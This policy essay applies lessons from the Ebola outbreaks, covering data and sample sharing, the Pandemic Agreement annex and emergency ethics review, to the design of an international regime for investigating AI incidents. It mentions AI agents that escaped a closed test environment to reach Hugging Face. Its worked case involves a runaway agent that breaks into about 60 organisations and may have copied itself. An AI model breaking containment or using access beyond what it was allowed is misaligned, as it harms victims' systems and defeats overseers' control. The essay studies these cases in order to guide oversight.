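For the next three months nobody published any new sequences, according to *Make outbreak research open access* (2015) by Yozwiak, Schaffner and Sabeti, three members of the Broad team. They knew others had sequenced virus from patients treated in the United States, and suspected many more genomes existed because thousands of samples had gone into researchers' freezers. Their article argues for the openness they had practised themselves, so it is not neutral, but anyone could check the gap in the public database.

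Later work shows how the missing data might have helped. *Real-time digital pathogen surveillance* describes a project that began sequencing inside Guinea in April 2015 and could group related cases within a few days of diagnosis. When researchers combined these results with data from Sierra Leone, they found that recent cases in the two countries clustered together, a pattern neither country could have seen in its own data. This strongly suggested that people were carrying the virus across the border. A laboratory at a treatment centre in Sierra Leone produced 554 genomes and helped trace unusual routes of infection, including through semen (*Rapid outbreak sequencing of Ebola virus in Sierra Leone identifies transmission chains*).

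### Why researchers held back

The fullest account of the barriers to sharing data is *Data Sharing during the West Africa Ebola Public Health Emergency* (2018), a case study based on 26 interviews and published by GloPID-R, an alliance of research funders. Scientists build careers on journal articles, and many feared that a journal would reject results they had already made public, or that somebody else would publish from their data first. Nobody was sure whether the data belonged to governments or to the people who had collected them. Many patients had never consented to research, and survivors risked being shunned if their names got out. Confidentiality was the barrier people cited most consistently.

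No agreed rules settled these questions, so the answer could depend on who was on duty. Under one contract with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the officer in charge changed every four weeks, and each made different decisions about sharing.

Weak health systems added to the confusion. Dozens of charities kept records in different formats, and Sierra Leone's health ministry gave WHO data that it sometimes withheld from the country's own Ebola response centre. Nigeria, which had far fewer cases, sent all its data through one emergency centre, and its health workers made 18,000 visits to the contacts of an infected traveller.

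Some drugs being tested against Ebola might also have treated other diseases, and at least two interviewees thought companies kept quiet about failed trials so that investors would not lose interest in those other uses.

The Human Genome Project had removed one of these obstacles in 1996, when the heads of its main laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to publish long stretches of sequence within 24 hours of producing them. In return, they kept the right to publish the first analysis of their own complete data. Yozwiak and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for outbreaks, with a head start of perhaps six months. An AI developer is likely to worry more about lawsuits than about credit, so an equivalent arrangement for AI would extend the proposed protection for honest notices to the evidence that follows them.

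### Blood samples taken abroad

African Arguments' *Stealing blood from West Africa* summarises a newspaper investigation which found that researchers from the United States, Britain, Germany and other countries had exported thousands of blood samples from the region without asking the patients. The governments of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone apparently knew little about it. Some of these governments wrote to the foreign laboratories to assert ownership, and some laboratories did not respond. Many of the patients the journalist interviewed would have agreed if asked.

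At least one large transfer did have official approval. Public Health England, then a British government agency, ran three diagnostic laboratories in Sierra Leone and moved most of their leftover samples to Britain in 2015. Sierra Leone's government approved the resulting collection, according to Public Health England's *Secure specimen transfer from Ebola Biobank to the UK* (2019). Sierra Leone's health ministry still owns the collection, which holds about 10,000 samples. But government approval does not establish that patients consented, and ownership is of limited use to scientists in Freetown while the samples are stored in England.

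Researchers took samples freely in 2014, and Guinea and Sierra Leone reacted by regulating access much more strictly, which has made the job harder for those who came later. GloPID-R's interviewees from charities, aid agencies and research groups all described legal access as a major obstacle to necessary work. A foreign team that copied a hospital's logs after an AI incident and then disappeared with them could expect the same reaction.

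American and British authorities also reportedly withheld some samples from West African researchers on security grounds, because Ebola could be used as a biological weapon. Governments will have similar reasons for keeping AI evidence secret, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a security concern is real or an excuse.

### Sharing as the default

In September 2015 WHO brought together researchers, journals, companies, funders and ministries from more than 20 countries to agree on better rules for sharing data and results. *Developing Global Norms for Sharing Data and Results during Public Health Emergencies* (Modjarrad, Moorthy and colleagues, 2016) reports the outcome. The participants agreed that sharing should be the default in an emergency, and that anyone who holds data back should have to explain why. The journals promised that early release would not count against a later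 article. Researchers would have to check preliminary results before releasing them, and should share negative results too. The participants also called for standard contracts, so that nobody would have to negotiate terms during an outbreak.

The policy statement that WHO later issued (WHO, 2016) makes sharing epidemiological data the default, but it recognises that the data belong to the country where they originate and lets countries opt out. It does not cover biological samples or telephone records, which are harder to share.

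Ebola trials offer some evidence on how far such a norm changes behaviour by itself. In April 2015 WHO asked for the main results of every clinical trial to appear in a public database within 12 months. By November 2017 the American trials register listed 35 completed Ebola trials, 30 of them past the deadline, and none had posted summary results there. Some had published in journals, a median of 338 days after the trial ended, which is respectable for a journal article but too slow to be useful during an outbreak. A default for sharing results needs a deadline and some penalty for missing it.

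### Vaccines in return for samples

Countries that hand over samples want something in return. In 2007 Indonesia announced that it had stopped sending bird flu viruses to WHO's laboratories, after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might never receive.

WHO's member states settled that dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries send influenza viruses to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. A vaccine manufacturer that wants the viruses signs a contract with WHO and chooses commitments from a list, such as donating around a tenth of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic or selling that share at an affordable price. Manufacturers that use the network also help pay its running costs.

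The framework shows that countries and companies can agree on such a trade in advance. But it covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and it deals mainly with physical samples, while companies can now do much of their work from a downloaded sequence. There has been no influenza pandemic since the framework was adopted, so nobody yet knows whether countries with vaccine factories would let the promised doses leave.

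The Pandemic Agreement, which states adopted on 20 May 2025 (WHO), is meant to extend the exchange of samples for vaccines and other benefits to more pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation. States cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which is to contain the detailed rules.

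### The annex in December 2026

The annex was due in May 2026 but is unfinished. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, gave negotiators another year, according to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), a briefing from Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation. After two weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). The official target is still the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

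One of the main disputes is over contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 states, many of them African, submitted draft contracts that would tie access to pathogens to enforceable benefit-sharing from the outset. The EU and other industrialised countries argue that full obligations at the earliest stage of research would slow the work, burden small companies and tempt users to get their material elsewhere. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost every regional bloc stressed contracts again at the opening of the September round.

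States also disagree about who controls the data, which *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information* (Patnaik, 2026) identifies as the central design problem. The African group wants countries to keep samples and raw data in national and regional institutions, with access through a WHO-coordinated network. The EU would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Both proposals give each sample a permanent identifier so that others can trace where it went, but they differ over who may download raw data and when a user starts to owe something in return.

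In September, negotiators were still working out which pathogens the annex covers and which laboratories and databases may take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates saw their positions converging. NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) quotes Suerie Moon, a global health researcher in Geneva, who was gloomier and described the agreement as being in "continued limbo."

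In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026), of the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, doubts that trading access to pathogens for a share of the benefits can work. A company can often get the same pathogen from another source, and proving which sequence a product came from may be technically impractical. Restricting access would also hinder the scientists who develop countermeasures. Love proposes enforcing benefit-sharing when a manufacturer seeks authorisation for a product and sells it, because governments have power over manufacturers then. The weakness of this plan is that the countries most in need of vaccines tend to have small markets, so richer countries would have to impose the condition on their behalf.

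### Who holds the evidence after an AI incident

Countries affected by an AI incident have less to trade than countries with virus samples, because a foreign company may hold most of the evidence. The evidence they do hold is still valuable. Developers know how a model behaves, but the organisations that use it see effects the developer never sees, according to *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts. Confidentiality clauses typically stop each side from seeing the other's data, so both can plausibly blame somebody else.

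Existing rules do little to help share evidence across borders. Under voluntary US guidance from October 2026, developers should reconstruct what an agent did, find the root cause and write a report before the system resumes work. The guidance also sets up channels for sharing information with three American agencies, according to Hoefer. In the EU, GovAI found no requirement for developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with the rest of the industry.

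Love's argument about leverage fits AI better than it fits vaccines. A group of states could require any developer that sells AI services in their countries to sign a standard contract on evidence. A vaccine company might be able to get a virus from another supplier, but a developer that wants customers in those countries would have to accept the contract. However, a small state acting alone would have little influence, and the requirement would not reach a developer that has no customers there or gives its model away.

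### Six kinds of evidence

Evidence from an AI incident varies greatly in how useful it is and how much harm it could do if misused. In the table, "cleared officials" are people whom their own government has vetted and the incident body has accepted.

| Evidence | Use | Main danger | Who needs it | How to share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical traces, such as server names and file fingerprints | Finding and blocking the agent | Warns the intruder | Every possible victim | Among contact points and defenders, then openly |
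| Agent logs | Reconstructing what the agent did and took | Victims' secrets and working attack methods | Victims and investigators | Extracts to each victim, full logs to cleared officials |
| User conversations | Showing whether a person directed the agent | Loss of privacy, political surveillance | Investigators, sometimes police | Relevant parts only, with legal approval |
| Safety test results | Showing whether the developer had seen the behaviour before | A guide to misuse, trade secrets | Regulators and other developers | Open summary, details to cleared officials |
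| Access to the model | Testing whether it would do the same again | Misuse, or copying through repeated queries | Technical investigators | Supervised sessions on the developer's premises |
| Model weights | Examining the model's inner workings | Irreversible theft, exposure of state secrets | Very few specialists | On the premises if at all, and never as a copy |

A short calculation shows why the same evidence should not go to everyone. If each recipient has a probability *q* of leaking it, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is

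P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the evidence, sharing it with five recipients gives about a 5% chance of a leak. Sharing it with all 197 parties to the health rules raises the chance to about 86%. The 1% figure is invented, but responders should only send all contact points material whose leak they could tolerate.

Technical traces usually meet that condition because they lose value within days as the intruder changes its methods, and every recipient can use them. Cyber security teams already mark such material with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share it. An AI regime could adopt the labels unchanged. Details of an unrepaired weakness need more care and should go first to whoever can fix it.

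Agent logs record the agent's methods and any data it copied, which may include patient records and passwords. Each victim needs to see only what the agent did on that victim's systems. Only investigators who have to reconstruct the agent's whole route need the full logs.

User conversations are the kind of evidence most open to abuse by governments. A state could invoke an emergency to read what its critics had asked a chatbot. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, treats preserving data and handing it over as separate steps. One member can ask another to have stored data preserved for at least 60 days, but the transfer then goes through legal assistance, which often takes months. An AI regime could keep these steps separate but set a deadline for the legal decision on the transfer. Research on user conversations also raises questions of consent, which ethics reviewers should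 handle.

States can share test results and access to the model through inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent called managed access. During a challenge inspection, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in some other way. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, which weakens the precedent.

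Investigators rarely need the weights themselves. They can learn whether an agent would repeat its behaviour by running it under supervision, and the developer's staff can do deeper analyses while inspectors watch. Requiring access to weights could also keep major powers out of the regime, since Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept such a requirement. If a developer has already published the weights, no access requirement is needed because anyone can study the model.

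### A schedule for handing over evidence

The schedule below starts when the developer has good reason to suspect that its own system is involved. The 24-hour period for the developer's first notice starts at the same time. The schedule draws on the outbreak rules and on arms inspection, and its deadlines would need to be tested in exercises.

| Deadline | The developer provides | Affected states and victims provide |
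|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Traces, the accounts and credentials the agent used, the weakness it exploited, and whether it is still running | Traces from victims' systems |
| 72 hours | Log extracts for each victim, a provisional timeline, a summary of earlier tests that showed similar behaviour, and supervised access to the model | Victims' logs, without patients' or customers' details |
| 14 days | Full logs and detailed test results for cleared officials, and user conversations where a court has approved | An estimate of the damage, and answers to the developer's technical questions |
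| 90 days | A report on causes and repairs, with a public version and lessons for other developers | Comments on the report, and confirmation that they have deleted personal data they no longer need |

Evidence that helps stop the harm should be shared before evidence that explains it. If an emergency has been declared, the developer should send the traces immediately instead of using the full 24 hours. Reports should also include searches that found nothing, because another investigator might otherwise repeat them.

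The final deadline looks feasible for a large company. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach within six weeks of recognising that its agents were involved, though it chose what to include. Air accident investigators issue a preliminary report after 30 days and aim to finish within a year. A complicated AI case may similarly need a provisional report at 90 days and a full one later.

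As in WHO's norms, the default would be to share evidence at the level given in the table of evidence. A developer or its home state could withhold an item, but by the same deadline it would have to describe the item, give a reason and offer another way to answer the question. Cleared experts from states with no stake in the incident would review the refusal. The incident body could not force a government to reveal a military secret, but it could make the refusal public. A developer that refused without a good reason would breach its contract and could lose access to the participating markets.

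### What states without AI developers get in return

Most states would join this regime as possible victims of an AI incident. They would need a reason to accept its duties, which are to preserve logs, let foreign specialists examine them and keep other countries' evidence confidential.

Poorer states should, at a minimum, be treated equally. They should receive traces at the same time as richer states, and log extracts that a hospital's technicians can use without a research laboratory. They should also have the right to nominate a member of the inspection team.

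States that receive the evidence will often need help using it. As in the influenza framework, a developer signing the contract could choose from a menu of commitments, such as free hours from its specialists, computing power for analysis or repair tools. For example, it might reserve a tenth of its incident staff's time for states without their own response team.

Lasting local capacity matters more than visits by experts. In the Sanger Institute's *Ebola sequencing data released to global research community* (2015), Jeremy Farrar, the Wellcome Trust's director, argued for building sequencing capacity in the affected countries so that nobody would have to fly samples out. Scientists in those countries had also asked why foreign laboratories did not at least include them in the research. An AI regime could pay for regional forensic laboratories, and local investigators could lead the analysis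 of local logs and sign the reports.

Some governments will ask for more, such as cheap access to the best AI models. This is reasonable, since they bear risks from an industry whose profits go elsewhere. But this demand would probably cause the kind of stalemate that has delayed the Pandemic Agreement. A narrower agreement to exchange evidence for protection and technical help is more likely to be ready before a serious incident.

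### The OECD's common reporting framework

Evidence from several countries is hard to combine if each describes the incident differently. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 criteria, some of them mandatory, cover the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, and the model with its data and task. Each country can use them alongside its own laws. A common framework is needed because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, earlier OECD work found that laws and databases disagree even on whether a near miss counts as an incident.

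The framework is voluntary, and it is more useful for describing and comparing incidents than for responding to them. A company could fill in every field without telling a hospital which address to block. The framework would work well as a cover sheet for each package of evidence, but the incident body would need to add fields for whether the system is still running, which records the developer has searched and who may see each attachment. The body could share the traces in the machine-readable formats that cyber security teams already use.

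### The worked case from day 4 to day 94

Suppose, as before, that the developer in State A recognises its agent on day 4 and the duty director declares an emergency four hours later. Suppose also that responders stop the spread a day after that, when about 60 organisations in States B, C and D have been affected.

| Day | Deadline | Evidence exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Immediate, because of the emergency | The developer's traces reach all contact points six hours after recognition |
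| 5 | 24 hours | The software supplier in B gets details of the weakness, and online services get a list of the accounts the agent used |
| 7 | 72 hours | Each of the 60 organisations gets its own log extract, B, C and D send victims' logs, and inspectors begin supervised tests in A |
| 18 | 14 days | Cleared officials receive the full logs and the detailed test results |
| 94 | 90 days | The developer reports on causes and repairs |

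By the time the traces go out on day 4, the agent has reached about 44 organisations, compared with 57 at the 24-hour limit. There are no user conversations to hand over, because the developer itself was running the agent.

Somebody has to check each log extract before it leaves State A, because the agent may have carried one hospital's patient records into another hospital's system. At half an hour each, the 60 extracts need 30 hours of work, which four people can finish in one long day. State D has no response team, so foreign specialists examine its hospitals' logs on computers inside State D, and an official from State D joins the inspectors in State A.

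The most likely dispute comes on day 18. State A may refuse to release the detailed test results because they show how well the agent can break into networks. State B mainly wants to know whether the agent had copied itself in an earlier test and when the developer's staff found out. Two specialists with security clearance from an uninvolved state could read the results on the developer's premises and answer only those questions. If the staff had known for months, State B's hospitals would have strong grounds to sue, so the reviewers should ask whether State A is withholding the results for security reasons or to protect the developer from lawsuits.

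## Ethics review of emergency research and untested measures

In August 2014 doctors had no proven treatment for Ebola, only experimental drugs and vaccines that had worked in animals. WHO's advisers agreed in one teleconference that doctors could offer these to patients. The first randomised trial of a treatment began seven months later and ended with too few patients to give a clear answer. Responders to an AI incident might also want to use an untested tool, such as a program that deletes a runaway agent from hospital computers, and they would need an ethical decision within hours.

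### The panel of August 2014

ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies, was the best known of the experimental drugs. Two American aid workers who had caught Ebola in Liberia were among the first to receive it. Other infected foreigners flew home to North America or Europe and got experimental treatment there, outside any trial, as *Design and analysis considerations in the Ebola_Tx trial evaluating convalescent plasma* recounts. Most African patients got only basic care, such as fluids, pain relief and drugs for other infections.

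On 11 August, three days after declaring the emergency, WHO put the matter to 12 advisers, including specialists in ethics, Ebola care and drug regulation. According to WHO's *Ethical considerations for use of unregistered interventions for Ebola viral disease* (2014), they talked for three hours and agreed unanimously that it was ethical to offer unproven treatments and vaccines on certain conditions:

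- **Evidence.** The product has worked safely in the laboratory and in animals, particularly in non-human primates.
- **Basic measures first.** Its use does not take staff or money away from the public health work that controls the outbreak.
- **Consent.** Patients choose freely after hearing how little anyone knows about the product. If a patient is too ill to decide, staff ask the family or community.
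- **Care.** Staff can provide standard treatment as well and deal with side effects.
- **Fairness.** Affected governments and communities help to set open rules for sharing scarce doses.
- **Data.** Doctors collect and share the results, and emergency use does not delay proper trials.

The advisers disagreed over who should receive untested measures first. Many favoured health workers, who risked their lives for others and were needed to control the outbreak. Others thought that patients in the community had an equal claim, particularly to treatment. The panel also did not settle how doctors could gather reliable data while giving every patient the best available care, and this became the main dispute of the following months.

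### Monitored emergency use

That October a WHO ethics group named this kind of treatment "monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions", or MEURI. *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials* (Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues, 2022) sets out WHO's current version, which has 12 criteria in four groups.

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Justification | There is a public health emergency, no satisfactory proven treatment and no way to start research immediately. The evidence suggests more benefit than risk, and use does not divert resources from effective care |
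| Oversight | A national authority and an ethics committee approve the use. Staff reduce the risks, share scarce supplies fairly and plan how patients will move into research or ordinary care |
| Consent | Each patient or a representative gives informed consent, and the authorities involve the community |
| Evidence | Staff monitor the results and share them quickly |

The framework treats emergency use as a step towards research and forbids using it to avoid research rules. In an emergency, staff may change how they record consent, but they must still obtain it.

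Doctors often ignored these limits during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mastroleo and colleagues describe a rapid spread of unproven treatments and warn that once a treatment is in wide use, researchers may find it impossible to test. Schaefer (2024) describes the framework as something of a middle ground between the ethics of treatment and the ethics of research. According to Epidemic Ethics (2022), it is also little known and complex. A version for AI emergencies would have to be shorter, because a duty officer will not work through 12 criteria in an emergency.

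### The dispute over randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the new treatment and which get the usual care. The groups should then be alike in everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in deaths to the treatment. *Ethics of randomized trials in a public health emergency* (London, Omotade and colleagues, 2018) describes disagreement over this method as one of the most prominent difficulties of the Ebola response.

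Supporters of randomised trials argued that without a comparison group, nobody could tell whether a drug worked, and that a lottery was the fairest way to share scarce doses. A committee of the US National Academies later concluded that randomised trials may be the most ethical design, because they find useful treatments fastest and expose the fewest people to harmful ones.

Opponents of randomised trials thought it wrong to give patients only usual care when so many died on it. They also doubted that there were enough doses for a large enough trial. The researchers who tested the antiviral drug favipiravir in Guinea gave it to every patient and compared the results with those of earlier patients. They agreed that randomisation was best whenever possible, according to *Experimental Treatment with Favipiravir for Ebola Virus Disease (the JIKI Trial)*. But they and the care workers objected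 to splitting families and villages at random, and feared that distrustful patients would avoid treatment centres altogether. Foreigners had been treated outside trials, which made it even harder to ask Africans to accept a control group.

Earlier patients are a poor comparison group for testing Ebola treatments because the death rate ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the patients' age and country (Alirol, Kuesel and colleagues, *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* (2017)). In a randomised trial of ZMapp, 37% of the patients on usual care died. If those patients had all received a useless drug, a comparison with almost any earlier group would have made it look effective. Death rates also depend on how early patients are treated. In a later trial in the DRC, 19% of patients who arrived within a day of their first symptoms died, compared with 47% of those who arrived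 after more than five days (NIH, *Investigational Drugs Reduce Risk of Death from Ebola Virus Disease* (2019)).

The supporters of randomised trials were right about the science. The opponents' concern about trust was also justified, but the trials in Guinea and the DRC showed that researchers could randomise without leaving anyone permanently untreated.

### What the trials found

The table gives the main results. "Delayed" means that people were offered the vaccine 21 days later.

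| Trial | Group | Result | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring vaccination, Guinea, 2015 | 2,119 people vaccinated at once | 0 cases from day 10 | 3,096 eligible people in delayed rings | 16 cases from day 10 |
| ZMapp, 2015–2016 | 36 on ZMapp and usual care | 8 deaths (22%) | 35 on usual care | 13 deaths (37%) |
| Four drugs, DRC, 2018–2019 | 174 on MAb114 | 61 deaths (35%) | 169 on ZMapp | 84 deaths (50%) |
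| | 155 on REGN-EB3 | 52 deaths (34%) | 154 on ZMapp in the same period | 79 deaths (51%) |
| | 175 on remdesivir | 93 deaths (53%) | 169 on ZMapp | 84 deaths (50%) |

In the Ebola vaccine trial in Guinea, whenever a laboratory confirmed a new case, the team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. They randomly assigned each of these groups, called "rings", to be offered the vaccine either at once or three weeks later, so that everyone eligible would get an offer. In *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*, Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017) estimated the vaccine's efficacy at 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68.9% to 100%. They had decided beforehand to exclude cases in the first nine days, because those people might have been infected before the vaccine could work.

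This main comparison may slightly overstate the vaccine's effect. It compares people who accepted vaccination with everyone eligible in the delayed rings, including those who refused, and people who accept a vaccine may also be more careful. Even so, 16 cases against none is a large difference. In July 2015, an independent safety board recommended ending the delayed group, although the interim result had not reached the strict statistical threshold the researchers had set in advance. From then on, every new ring received the vaccine immediately.

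The ZMapp trial was designed for 200 patients but enrolled only 72 between March 2015 and January 2016, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *Anti-Ebola therapy for patients with Ebola virus disease* points out that this was 0.25% of all patients in the epidemic. The researchers calculated a 91.2% probability that ZMapp was better than usual care alone, short of the 97.5% they had required. The death rate was 15 percentage points lower with ZMapp, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 36 points lower to 7 points higher. If the trial had enrolled all 200 patients and the death rates had been the same, the same kind of calculation would have given an interval from about 2 to 27 points lower, and ZMapp would probably have met the required threshold.

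*A randomized, controlled trial of Ebola Virus Disease therapeutics*, by Mulangu, Dodd and colleagues, reports a trial of four drugs in the DRC. Every patient received an experimental drug, so nobody received usual care alone. The trial enrolled 681 patients from November 2018 to August 2019. After reviewing data from 499 of them, its safety board recommended giving new patients only MAb114 or REGN-EB3. The trial produced this result even though violent attacks forced staff to evacuate treatment centres, so an unstable region does not rule out a randomised trial.

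ZMapp, the drug that foreign aid workers had received first, was clearly worse than two of the other drugs in the trial. The trial can't show whether ZMapp was better than nothing, because every group received a drug. But if the 169 patients on ZMapp had died at the same rate as those on MAb114, about 25 fewer of them would have died.

### What the late start cost

Most of the Ebola trials planned in West Africa reached no conclusion before the epidemic ended, according to Brueckner, Titman and colleagues (2018) in *Performance of different clinical trial designs to evaluate treatments during an epidemic*. Researchers could have enrolled many more patients in 2014, when the epidemic was at its height. Brueckner and colleagues used records from the epidemic to compare trial designs and found that frequent interim checks, with the option of stopping early, worked better than a single analysis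 at the end.

The vaccine trials were also late, and transmission was already falling by the time they were ready (*Designs for Vaccine Studies*). The Guinea trial could still succeed because its ring design took it to wherever new cases appeared. An earlier vaccine might not have changed the epidemic much, since modelling of Sierra Leone suggested it would have added little to isolation and contact tracing. The greater loss was in knowledge, as doctors in the DRC began the 2018 outbreak without knowing which of four drugs to use, and almost 700 patients had to take part in a trial to find out.

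The chance to do research on an AI incident could end even sooner. Responders may repair most of the affected computers within days, and afterwards nobody could compare two repair methods under real conditions.

### How the ethics committees worked

WHO's research ethics committee has 27 independent members and normally meets once a month. For Ebola, some of them volunteered for a sub-committee that would review studies at short notice. Alirol and colleagues report that between August 2014 and April 2016 the committee reviewed 24 new protocols (the written study plans that committees approve before a study starts) and 22 amendments.

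| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Complete submission to first decision | 5.8 working days |
| First decision to researchers' reply | 6.9 working days |
| Reply to final approval | 5.7 working days |
| Complete submission to final approval, all studies | 15 working days |

The total is less than the sum of the steps because the committee approved some studies without asking for changes. The slowest approval took 32 working days. Researchers took longer to answer the committee than the committee took to judge their plans. Many of its questions were about avoidable faults, such as contradictory rules on who could take part or consent forms full of legal jargon.

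WHO's committee accounted for fifteen working days, a small part of the almost eight months between the emergency declaration and the first randomised ring in Guinea. Duplicate reviews were a bigger problem. The ring trial needed approval from Guinea's drug regulator, Guinea's ethics committee, WHO's committee and a Norwegian one, and its extension to Sierra Leone needed two more approvals. Another vaccine trial in Sierra Leone needed three, although the national bodies finished most of their reviews within a month despite receiving many applications (*EBOVAC-Salone*). *Research Ethics Committees (RECs) and epidemic response* calls the need for both local and foreign approvals a serious hindrance and blames inexperience and poor coordination. If one committee asks for a change, the researchers may have to go back to all the others.

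Alirol and colleagues recommend a joint committee with members from every country and institution involved. African regulators tried something similar during the epidemic by examining vaccine trials together, with support from WHO. A joint committee may face legal obstacles, since a country cannot easily hand over the power to protect its own citizens.

Much of the work can also happen before an outbreak. *Ethics preparedness* (Saxena, Horby and colleagues, 2019) presents an expert panel's recommendations for making ethics review easier during outbreaks. Researchers can write a standard protocol in advance and have the committees approve everything except the details that depend on the outbreak, such as the place and the drug. They can also design a trial so that new products can be added later. The four-drug trial in the DRC began with three drugs and added REGN-EB3 two months later by amending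 the protocol.

### The trials of 2026

Research began faster in the 2026 outbreak than in West Africa, at least for treatments. The PARTNERS trial opened to patients in the DRC on 2 July (WHO's *Patient enrolment begins in a scientific trial*, 2026), 46 days after the emergency declaration. In the West African outbreak, the ZMapp trial opened about seven months after the declaration.

Vaccines took longer. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) reports that the first participant in the Tumaini trial received a dose in Bunia in late October, more than five months after the declaration. By then the DRC had well over 5,700 confirmed cases. The trial started with Ervebo, the vaccine from the Guinea trial, which is licensed only for the Zaire species of the virus. The trial is testing whether it also protects against the Bundibugyo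 species.

In early November expert groups recommended adding two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo to the running trial (WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026)). The first participants received one of them, developed at Oxford, on 30 November, within four weeks of the recommendation. This shows how much time a trial open to new products can save. Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026) reports that doses of the other vaccine, from Moderna, had already reached the country. A trial also needs doses, staff and safe sites, so we cannot tell from these dates how much of the five-month wait was due to ethics review. In late November WHO was still calling for faster research in its updated recommendations.

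### Which acts need review in an AI emergency

Most steps in an AI response do not need approval from an ethics board. A developer can stop its own agent, and a hospital can change its own passwords. Compulsory shutdowns need legal limits, but those are mainly a matter for governments and courts. Four acts do need ethics review because they put people at risk who have not agreed to the risk and may not know about it.

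**Rerunning a dangerous model.** Investigators may need to rerun a model involved in an incident to learn whether it would repeat its behaviour. But OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to be closed, so a careless rerun could cause a second incident.

A court can decide whether the law allows investigators to obtain users' private conversations with a chatbot. An ethics board would ask whether the purpose justifies reading them and whether the investigators could read less. For example, a program could first search for traces of the incident, so that investigators open only the conversations that match.

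Releasing an untested countermeasure is the closest parallel to using an unproven drug. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that deleted another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch without asking the computers' owners. Welchia's traffic then disrupted networks. The FBI did better in 2021, when it removed hackers' access tools from hundreds of American mail servers. It had a court's permission and deleted only the tools, though many owners didn't learn of the operation until afterwards.

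Responders may want to withhold a warning so that they can watch an intruder secretly, or until a patch exists for a weakness. Meanwhile, some organisations stay exposed without knowing it. In the Ebola vaccine trial in Guinea, people assigned to delayed vaccination also had to wait for protection, but they knew about the danger and had agreed to wait.

Software differs from medicine in ways that matter for the review. Unlike doctors, engineers can test a program on a copy of a hospital's system, and they can often undo a bad change by restoring a backup. But a fault in a program can hit every identical system at once, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024, whereas doctors trying a drug have some chance to notice harm in the first patients.

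### A standing ethics board

The design below is based partly on the health committees. No such board exists for AI emergencies, so the design's numbers and time limits are guesses that should be corrected through exercises.

The incident body would appoint about 20 members for a single term of four years. Any five could form a panel, provided that they included:

- a computer security engineer
- somebody who runs an essential service, such as a hospital or power network
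- a specialist in ethics
- a lawyer who knows privacy and human rights law
- a lay member with no professional interest in AI.

WHO's Ebola sub-committee had no lay member. The board should include one, because specialists can easily forget how a measure looks to the people it affects. At least one of its five members should come from an affected state or its region. Members would live in different time zones and take turns on call. The board would be separate from the director and the committee that declare emergencies, since officials who want a measure should not judge whether it is ethical.

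The rules on conflicts of interest must be strict, but they can't exclude everyone who understands advanced AI:

- Members hold no shares in AI developers and do not work for one.
- A member who has taken money from a company within three years stands aside from any case that involves the company or a direct competitor.
- Nobody votes on a measure that they helped to design, or on one that their own government has proposed.
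- The developer's engineers may answer questions but leave before the panel decides.
- The board publishes every member's financial interests.

States joining the regime would accept the board's ethics review instead of requiring one from their own committees, which would avoid repeated approvals like those in 2015. Each state could still refuse a measure on its own territory.

### Approved plans and a clock of hours

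The board would approve standard protocols for all four acts before any emergency. During an incident, responders would only need to show that the facts fit the approved protocol.

| Act | Conditions in the standard protocol | If the facts do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a model | No internet connection, invented targets, no real passwords, and a person who can cut the power | Decision in 4 hours |
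| Read conversations | A court's approval, an automated search first, names hidden, and no use for any other purpose | Decision in 24 hours |
| Release a countermeasure | Tests on copies, the owner's consent, a small first group, and a tested way to undo it | Decision in 4 hours |
| Withhold a warning | A written reason, no known danger to life, and an end after 12 hours | Decision in 2 hours |

If a request fits, one on-call board member would confirm the facts within 30 minutes. For any other request, the board's staff would spend the first hour checking that it was complete and would phone the responders about any gaps. This should prevent most of the exchanges that took WHO's committee and its researchers so much time. An independent engineer would report on the technical risks, just as WHO's committee required a scientific review before its own.

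If a panel missed its deadline, the measure could not start, because the panel's silence should not count as approval when responders want to alter other people's computers. The panel would look at the first results within 24 hours, and every approval would lapse after seven days unless the panel renewed it.

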